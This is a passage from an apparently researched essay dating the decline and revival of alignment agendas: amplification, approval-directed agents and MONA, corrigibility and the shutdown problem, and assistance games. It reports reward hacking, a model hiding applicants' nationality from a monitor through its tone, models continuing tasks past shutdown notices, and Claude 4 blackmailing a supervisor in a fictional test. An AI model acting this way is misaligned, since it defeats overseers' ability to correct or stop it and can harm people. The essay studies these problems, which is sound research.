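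Ought shrank because its board thought a company could raise more money for the mission than a nonprofit could, not because anyone had refuted factored cognition or grants had dried up. Judging by the sums above, the board was right about the money, but most of the people who might have continued the original experiments now worked on a commercial product.

The annual reviews of the field record little remaining work on these agendas. In 2023 Gavin named two people under task decomposition, both from the Ought and Elicit line of work, and listed Elicit's entire $9 million as the agenda's resources. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists no names, outputs or funding for task decomposition. Both editions describe recursive reward modelling as "supposedly not dead". The 2023 edition includes it among the tools that OpenAI's Superalignment team would build. That team was gone by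 the 2024 edition, which attributes the plan to OpenAI instead.

### Does process supervision count as a revival?

Process supervision rewards a model for each step of its reasoning, either alongside its final answer or instead of it. Farquhar and colleagues trace the method to DeepMind work from November 2022, which OpenAI researchers followed up in May 2023. On a generous reading, process supervision was a revival of amplification.

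The aims are close, since both methods replace one judgement that is too hard for a person with several easier ones. Ought argued for supervising how a system reaches an answer, and the Future of Life Institute cited that work in its grant summary. There are also personal links, at least to the related proposals. Leike led the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling and co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper, and Geoffrey Irving led the original debate paper and co-wrote DeepMind's paper.

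But unlike process supervision, amplification makes the supervisor stronger in each round, so that people can eventually supervise work they could not have judged at the start. In process supervision, someone, or a model trained on their judgements, must already be able to tell a good step from a bad one. For example, checking a long proof line by line works only if some mathematician understands each line.

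Whichever side of this disagreement is right, process supervision isn't a revival. The DeepMind paper came only 14 months after OpenAI's book summaries, and OpenAI's own paper on process supervision came 20 months after them. Ought also had staff and money throughout. If process supervision belongs to the same agenda, then the agenda never went dormant, and if it doesn't, it is later work on the same problem.

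Reasoning models are a weaker candidate. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* raises the possibility that OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, was "the revenge of factored cognition". o1 does break problems into steps, but OpenAI trained it to get better at hard tasks, and a single model chooses and carries out the steps, with no human coordinating copies. Under the rule for renamed work, this resemblance doesn't count.

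More recent work on decomposition may fit better. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, by Florian Mai and colleagues, which Arb Research included in its list for 2025, sketches a way to train a model to split complex tasks into subtasks that people can still guide. The aim is recognisably the old one, as is much of the method. But it is only a plan, so it would be at most a provisional revival until experiments followed.

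### Approval returns with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect reward. In these hacks, no single step earns the extra reward, and a person watching might not see anything wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits early steps with the rewards that come later. At step $i$, it favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the expected total from there to the end of the task:

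$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_j$ is the situation at step $j$, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops everything after the current step and adds a rating:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the overseer can recognise in advance.

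A grid game called Camera Dropbox shows the difference. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15 (invented numbers). Under ordinary training, the agent learns the trick because it earns 1.85 points instead of 0.95. With MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and earns little approval because the overseer sees no use for it, and the later reward for the second box doesn't count toward that step.

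The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

| Test | Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | trivial tests, high reward and poor code | lower reward, better code on separate tests |
| Loan application | rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the new text | smuggles nationality into the text and scores higher than it could without it | roughly the best score possible without nationality |
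| Camera Dropbox | push one box into a hole | blocks the camera and pushes in two | pushes in one box |

In the loan test, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but its tone changed with the applicant's nationality. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. The model's later decision depended on this difference in tone.

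These tests demonstrate the mechanism convincingly, but the researchers designed all three to make multi-step cheating possible and rewarding. In the programming test, they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The tests don't show how often such cheating would arise in ordinary use, or how much MONA would reduce performance there. Farquhar and colleagues expect some reduction, since an agent that needs approval for each step would probably never find a move like the one that baffled experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

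MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect. It removes the incentive for longer schemes, but a model could still pursue one for other reasons. Richard Ngo raised this objection to short-sighted training in 2020, and it resembles Christiano's worry about internal goals.

### How much MONA owes to the 2014 essay

In their review of earlier work, Farquhar and colleagues credit Christiano's essay directly, writing that it "sets out a similar conceptual target to our foresight approval", which they formalise and test. This only just meets the requirement for a documented link, because they acknowledge a similar target but do not say that they got the method from the essay.

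In one respect their results count against the essay. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources Hugh might use to rate an action. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan test by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its score as the approval. The cheating came back, because the model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone. So approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, a stricter condition than Christiano set.

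Researchers had tried to use the idea at least once before. In November 2020, a DeepMind team published decoupled approval, a method that built on Christiano's proposal and aimed to stop agents from tampering with their own feedback. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as similar to MONA but with stronger assumptions and a more conceptual implementation, and they cite no later experiments with it. It therefore looks like an isolated paper, which doesn't count as a revival under the definition.

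For years, companies had trained chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, which rewards each response for how good it looks and not for its later effects. This is close to what MONA does with a one-step horizon, but it doesn't count as work on the approval-directed agenda, because avoiding long-range optimisation was a by-product. The companies trained on single responses because those are easy to rate, and they moved to longer tasks once they could.

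A revival also needs follow-up within two years. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, provided some in March 2026. Heath first checked the data that the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network version of the game. The agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none with MONA. This confirms the published figures, but Heath did not repeat the training runs, so it isn't a fresh replication.

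The new experiment replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between them as the approval. The best version never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These results are hard to interpret. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The lack of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that rarely does anything useful has few chances to cheat.

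### Two dated records

Amplification's record depends on what counts as the same agenda. The proposal date below is the date of the 2018 paper, but Christiano was already collecting work towards the method in 2016.

| Amplification | If process supervision counts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | October 2018 | October 2018 |
| Start of dormancy | none | September 2023, when Ought wound down; September 2021 if its work on Elicit is set aside |
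| Revival | none, because there was no dormancy | none confirmed; the 2025 plan by Mai and colleagues is a possible start |
| Total lag | none | 8 years 2 months by December 2026 and still open, or six to seven years if the 2025 plan leads to further work |

The last column, which excludes process supervision, fits the definitions better because process supervision lacks the loop that gave amplification its name. By that column's count, amplification is a censored case for now.

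The record for approval-directed agents is firmer, although the follow-up consists mainly of one small study.

| Approval-directed agents | Date or interval |
|---|---|
| Proposal | December 2014 |
| Last work before the gap | November 2020 (decoupled approval) |
| Revival | January 2025 (MONA) |
| Follow-up | March 2026 (Heath) |
| Dormant interval | 4 years 2 months, or about ten years if decoupled approval was too slight to count as substantial work |
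| Total lag | 10 years 1 month |

Someone who treated decoupled approval as the revival would get a total lag of 5 years 11 months instead.

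## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gently because they have no distant goal to protect. Corrigibility researchers want the same tolerance of correction from agents that do pursue goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent has default incentives to resist. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

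Work on the problem declined after 2017 and picked up again in 2023 and 2024, before the best-known tests in which language models resisted shutdown.

### Why an agent would interfere with its off switch

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse with the goal of shipping as many parcels as possible. It can't ship any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the off switch, even if it places no value on its own survival.

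The obvious fix, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent expects to earn 100 points by carrying on. It gains by preventing the press if shutting down earns 90 points, and by pressing the button itself or alarming someone into pressing it if shutting down earns 110.

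According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to be one that leaves the shutdown button alone, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

### Utility indifference

The main candidate solution was to make the AI's payoff exactly the same whether or not it was shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever enough AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

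Write $U_N$ for the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ for the utility it gets from shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent also receives a compensation payment that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a, \text{press}]$$

If the probability of a press is $p$, the agent's expected utility is

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a, \text{press}] + \theta(a)\big) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}]$$

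The probability $p$ has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. However, an agent certain that nobody would press the button would also maximise the right-hand side. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) credits Soares and colleagues with spotting two problems that follow.

One problem is that the agent has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working. If the button's wire frays, the agent won't use any resources to repair it, because it plans as if the wire will never carry a signal.

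The other problem, called managing the news, is that the agent can still have a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it will soon learn whether a shipment is worth 10 or 0, with equal chances. If it does nothing, its expected utility given that the button isn't pressed is 5. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the news is bad, the button goes unpressed only when the shipment is worth 10, so that expected utility rises to 10.

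Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and called the problem "wide-open". Armstrong's 2010 note offered a technique but did not set out an agenda around it, so the proposal date is 18 October 2014, when MIRI announced Soares and colleagues' report in *New paper* (2014). The report was presented at a workshop in Texas three months later.

### The first wave

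*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addressed the narrower problem of finding learning algorithms whose eventual behaviour doesn't depend on being interrupted. For example, if staff keep stopping a cleaning robot near the stairs, the robot may learn to avoid the stairs or the staff. Orseau and Armstrong found that one standard method, Q-learning, already had the property they wanted and that others could be modified to have it.

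The off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, also appeared in 2016. It is an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person whose goals it doesn't fully know. Suppose a robot is considering booking a trip for its user. It thinks there is a 60% chance the trip is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance it is worth −10 (these numbers are also invented).

| Robot's choice | What happens | Expected value |
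|---|---|---|
| Book the trip | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | nothing | 0 |
| Wait for the user | the user allows a good trip and switches the robot off before a bad one | 6 |

Waiting is best because the user knows something that the robot doesn't. In general, if $U$ is the uncertain value of the action and the user always decides correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

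so the robot never loses by leaving the switch in the user's hands. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain what the user wants. It also shrinks if the user makes mistakes. With an error rate of $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, and the robot does better to ignore the user once $e$ exceeds 40%.

The robot's beliefs also have to be roughly right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a robot whose model of the possible goals is wrong (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for assistance games). If a programming error rules out the possibility that the user dislikes trips, the robot has no reason to defer when the user reaches for the switch. The paper concludes that value learning does not necessarily make a system respect a shutdown command. It also tries to add utility indifference to this set-up, but leaves open how to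 implement it satisfactorily.

### The thin years

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which introduces a new shutdown test, cites earlier proposals for removing an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. Four date from 2016 and 2017, one from 2020, and the rest from 2025 or later. The list is selective, and publication dates lag behind first drafts, but it suggests that little work followed the early proposals until about 2025.

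The 2020 entry is by Koen Holtman, whose *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* first appeared in August 2019. It describes an agent that meets six requirements for corrigibility, including that it builds no sub-agents that people can't shut down. The result depends on several formal conditions and some physical design measures. If the result holds, Holtman answered much of what Soares and colleagues had left open, but few people seem to have noticed. More than four years later, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

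Thornley objects that the agent in Holtman's design behaves as if it will certainly never be shut down, so it would invest for the long term even when it was almost sure to be shut down before the investment paid off. Thornley also points out that Holtman specified a utility function but no method for training an agent to have it.

Researchers still thought the problem was worth studying during these years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of possible research directions, included corrigibility and suggested experiments with mechanisms other than uncertainty about rewards. But MIRI had changed its research strategy, and no other group had taken over the agenda.

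The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* listed three full-time equivalents for corrigibility. That may overstate the number, because the entry covered the broader project of predicting the properties of advanced AI with formal models. Gavin linked to a discussion thread, called its comments "extremely good", and added that "none of the authors are working on this". The same entry mentions "Holtman's neglected result".

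### Theory returns

In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt published a stricter definition of what it means for an agent to accept shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), accepted in December 2023, proposed building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. It argued that such a system would avoid some dangerous incentives and that its attempts to get switched off could warn of dangerous capabilities.

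Thornley's work began as an entry in the AI Alignment Awards, a prize competition. It contains a theorem that generalises the warehouse example. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, an agent that prefers staying on will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers being off will try to get it pressed.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between being shut down and staying on. This differs from utility indifference, where the agent values both options equally, so one extra dollar on either side would decide its choice. Thornley wants a lack of preference that persists despite small bonuses, much as someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose after one employer adds a dollar to the salary.

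The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. The agent ranks trajectories that end at the same time, but has no preference between those that end at different times. If it can choose the shutdown time directly, it picks one at random and then does the best work it can in the time available.

Real agents mostly face gambles, because they can't be sure when shutdown will come. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent "neutral", meaning that it never gives anything up just to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. A test question from later experiments presents such a choice, in which a model summarising a legal case can spend some effort on a script that makes early shutdown less likely.

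| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser writes the script because doing so raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent compares scores separately for early and late shutdown. The script lowers the score by two points in both cases, so the agent does not interfere with shutdown.

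Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn \$1 legally or steal \$2. Either way, it will earn another \$100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing carries a 99% chance of shutdown before then, compared with 1% for working legally. On average, the user would gain \$100 from legal work and \$3 from theft. But theft yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals.

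Thornley replies that the thieving agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft so that it chooses work instead. Developers would have to get POST right on the first attempt, but could correct everything else later. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can repair, but a weaker one for a reckless act that does permanent damage before anyone shuts the agent down.

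Thornley also concedes that neutral agents can manage the news, a problem utility indifference also had. But they could do so only by binding themselves in advance, which Thornley expects would use up resources and usually be visible.

### From theorems to trained models

In July 2024, Thornley, Roman and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their reward function gives less reward for a shutdown time that the agent has already chosen often, so the agent does best by mixing its choices. They tested it on simple agents moving around small grids.

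In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In October they reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier language-model results, and they reran the experiments with larger models. In the corrected version, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two shutdown times. The same models scored below 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning.

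The more important test used gambles the models had not seen in training, like the legal summary. The share of answers in which the models gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the training carries over as the theory predicts, but the effect was modest and the models only chose between written options.

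Thorstad thinks neutral agents lose too much usefulness. If pressing a button would let a neutral agent keep working and collect more coins, the agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could gain. Cullen and colleagues score usefulness relative to how long the agent has chosen to run, so their near-perfect scores don't include this loss.

Other theoretical work has continued alongside POST. Max Harms's *CAST: Corrigibility As Singular Target* (2024) proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, so that no other goal competes with it. In 2025, Ram Potham built on the proposal, and Harms published a critique of his own idea, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, which Arb Research included in that year's list. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the Soares criteria it considers across a broad class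 of environments. This result offers a general explanation for the 2015 failures, at least for agents that maximise one stream of reward.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Evidence from language models came after theoretical work had revived. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

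Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, ran a more systematic test the same year. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models solved a series of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

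OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

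Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. The models had been told to finish the problems, and nobody had made clear that they should request the next problem and let the shutdown happen. When the researchers explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that shutdown meant being wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

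The second result is particularly hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, because the threat of being wiped should have strengthened that drive. Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, since 67% is a high rate after an explicit clarification. Still, the tests mostly show models putting an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown notice. This resembles the warehouse agent's behaviour, except that a clear instruction was usually enough to change what the models did.

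Theoretical work therefore revived one to two years before these results. Progress in AI may well have prompted the revival, since Thornley's early papers cited the prospect of powerful agents in the near future, but observed resistance to shutdown could not have.

### More papers, few people

The annual reviews show publications returning without a clear increase in staff.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
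|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on corrigibility | one | one | two |
| Estimated FTEs | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 in each |
| People named | 3 | 5 | 6 and 1 |
| Outputs listed | none | 3 | 10 and 9 |
| Funding | DeepMind, no sum | unknown | none listed |

The jump in outputs exaggerates the recovery. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, appears in both the 2024 and the 2025 lists. Three of the nine outputs in the second 2025 entry are about cryptography or hidden backdoors in neural networks, which have little to do with the problem that Soares and colleagues posed. The staffing bands are too wide to show whether the number of people grew from three to four or from three to nine.

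Much of the revival depends on one person, Thornley, having changed careers. He had worked mainly on the moral importance of future generations before turning to AI, with posts at the Center for AI Safety and then at Oxford. His collaborators on the 2024 experiments came from four other places, counting one researcher with no institution. Follow-up work has been steady enough to count as a revival, but publications could quickly drop off if Thornley left the field.

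### The dated record

The date of the revival depends on which papers count as part of the agenda. Alexander Turner and others published theorems in 2021 and 2022 on why agents tend to seek power, which help explain why agents might resist shutdown. The dates below exclude those papers because they analyse the incentive without proposing a way to remove it. Counting them would move the revival to 2021, more than three years after the last paper of the first wave.

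Holtman's 2019 paper is another borderline case. It came about 23 months after the last paper of the first wave, just short of the two years that define dormancy, so it doesn't count as a revival. It can count as the last substantial work before the gap, so the table gives two starting dates.

| Corrigibility | Date or interval |
|---|---|
| Proposal | October 2014 |
| Last work before the gap | September 2017, or August 2019 if Holtman's paper counts |
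| Revival | 2023, or July 2024 at the latest if it starts with Thornley's proposal |
| Follow-up | POST-agency in May 2025, experiments on language models in 2026 |
| First prominent shutdown-resistance tests | 2025 |
| Dormant interval | about three and a half to seven years |
| Total lag | just over eight to just under ten years |

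## Assistance games

In assistance games, which include the off-switch game, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, June 2016) proposed these games as a formal definition of the alignment problem.

It is hard to say whether this agenda ever went dormant. Researchers published on it in most years, and the Berkeley centre behind much of the work had multi-year grants throughout. But the method handled only very small problems until April 2025.

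### A shared goal that only one player knows

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning and adopts the inferred goal will want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, which rules out their changing their behavior to teach the robot.

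They replaced it with a game for two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$:

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The goal is a parameter $\theta$ from $\Theta$, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive. $P_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Only the human sees $\theta$. Because the players share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming either behaviour.

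In their example, a person who needs office supplies makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, with every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A robot that had to act first would make 50 of each, for an expected score of 50 points. If it waits to see what the person makes, it can make 90 of the preferred item when the preference is strong, which raises its expected score to about 67.8. If it couldn't watch, it would still gain by asking the person for $\theta$, as long as asking lowered the score by less than about 17.8 points.

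The person also has a reason to act differently because the robot is watching. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Making two staples earns the person 1.02 points, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 points to gain 4.1.

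Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the state of the world and its beliefs about $\theta$. This made the problem far easier than cooperative games in general, but it was still a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning with hidden information. Solving one exactly means planning for every belief the robot might hold, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible goals grows. Their experiments used a robot on a small grid, with simulated teachers and goals described by three or ten numbers.

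### Steady papers on small problems

Much of the later work tried to reduce the computation or to model the person more realistically. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) used models from cognitive science in which people choose informative actions and learners interpret them as such. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

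A robot that expects to be taught can go wrong if the person is simply doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proved that this mismatch is worse than the reverse, in which the person teaches and the robot takes their actions at face value. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considered people who are still learning what they like. A robot could help them, but one that ignored their learning sometimes left them worse off than having no robot.

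In October 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues made the general case for the approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They argued that an assistant that learns and acts in the same process can choose its questions according to what the task requires and postpone a decision until it knows more, while a system that learns a reward before acting on it can do neither.

Researchers outside Berkeley also contributed, including Woodward, Finn and Hausman with *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020). *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studied a learner that infers the goal while acting alongside the person. Around 2022, researchers extended the framework to advising people whose goals and biases are both unknown. In May 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented an assistant that inferred goals from instructions as well as actions.

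Two other papers pursue the same aim without using a hidden goal. *AvE* (2020) rewards an assistant for increasing a person's ability to affect the world, whatever they want to do with it, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends that idea over longer periods. They count as later work on the same problem, but not as work on assistance games.

Lawrence Chan, who began the bandit paper as an intern in 2017, looked back on it in 2026 in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. Chan wrote that assistance games "never really saw much traction" because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers were training language models on human ratings, with no second player and no explicit uncertainty about what people want.

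Deep learning also offered no guarantee of producing the machine the theory describes, which is uncertain about the person's goal and reasons accordingly. Training a neural network only shapes its behaviour on the training examples, and many networks could produce that behaviour without reasoning in this way. Someone who expected advanced AI to come from deep learning could therefore admire the theory and still work on something else.

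### A well-funded centre

None of this shows up in the funding. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, announced a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Open Philanthropy later gave $705,000 over two years to a Berkeley charity that supported the Center's research. A renewal in January 2021 provided $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

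The annual commitment roughly doubled, from $1.1 million to $2.4 million, while the method was still confined to toy problems. The $12,222,246 that Gavin recorded for the Center in 2021 is probably this five-year renewal plus smaller grants, since it exceeds the renewal by exactly $267,000. It also looks too large for one year's spending. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gave only a 50% chance that, within two years, the Center would both be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

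None of these grants was specifically for assistance games. Gavin's entry for the Center's work on reward learning has a question mark in place of a staff estimate. The grants show that people who understood the method had jobs, but not how many of them worked on it.

Research on assistance games in these years is better described as slow and continuous than as dormant. Output was small, but it had never been large, so it had not declined from an earlier peak.

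### How AssistanceZero plans

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., April 2025) made the method work on a much larger problem. Russell and Anca Dragan, two of the four researchers behind the 2016 proposal, were co-authors. An assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, but the assistant can't see the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, and allows about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

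The program extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves by simulating what might follow, which requires knowing the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are right. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict both, as well as to suggest actions and estimate future reward. The search then works as follows:

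1. Pick a promising action for the assistant.
2. Sample the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Update the beliefs about the goal and average the reward over them.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, estimate its value, and use the result to revise the scores of the earlier actions.

The averaging in step 3 is

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

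where $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history including the two new actions, and $\hat{p}$ is the network's estimate of how likely each goal is. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose the network gives a 40% chance that a certain spot should hold a brick (an invented figure). Placing one is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. If the person then lays bricks on either side and the chance rises to 90%, the same action is worth 0.8.

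A standard learning algorithm called PPO had failed at this task. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With extra rewards and training signals, it built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. One of these changes rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

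### The Minecraft results

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real people's actions poorly. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training AI, testing them on 1,000 houses outside the training set.

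| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house with different helpers, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. It learned from corrections, so when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

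This is good evidence that the method can scale. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full training on human ratings, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The participants also had a blueprint, so the study did not test people who are unsure what they want. It measured helpfulness and did not test the claim that such assistants have no incentive to deceive.

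The worry about deep learning also remains. The network did just as well with the search switched off after training, building 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with the search on. It had learned to act like a planner that is uncertain about the goal, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would stay cautious in a very different task.

### Language models and new theory

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training chatbots in the same way, with messages as moves and a hidden task as the goal. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) did something similar that December, training a language model to weigh the drawbacks of asking questions.

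*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) is the clearest follow-up that uses language models. It treats a conversation as an assistance game and solves the game approximately, without further training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking, much as in the paperclip example.

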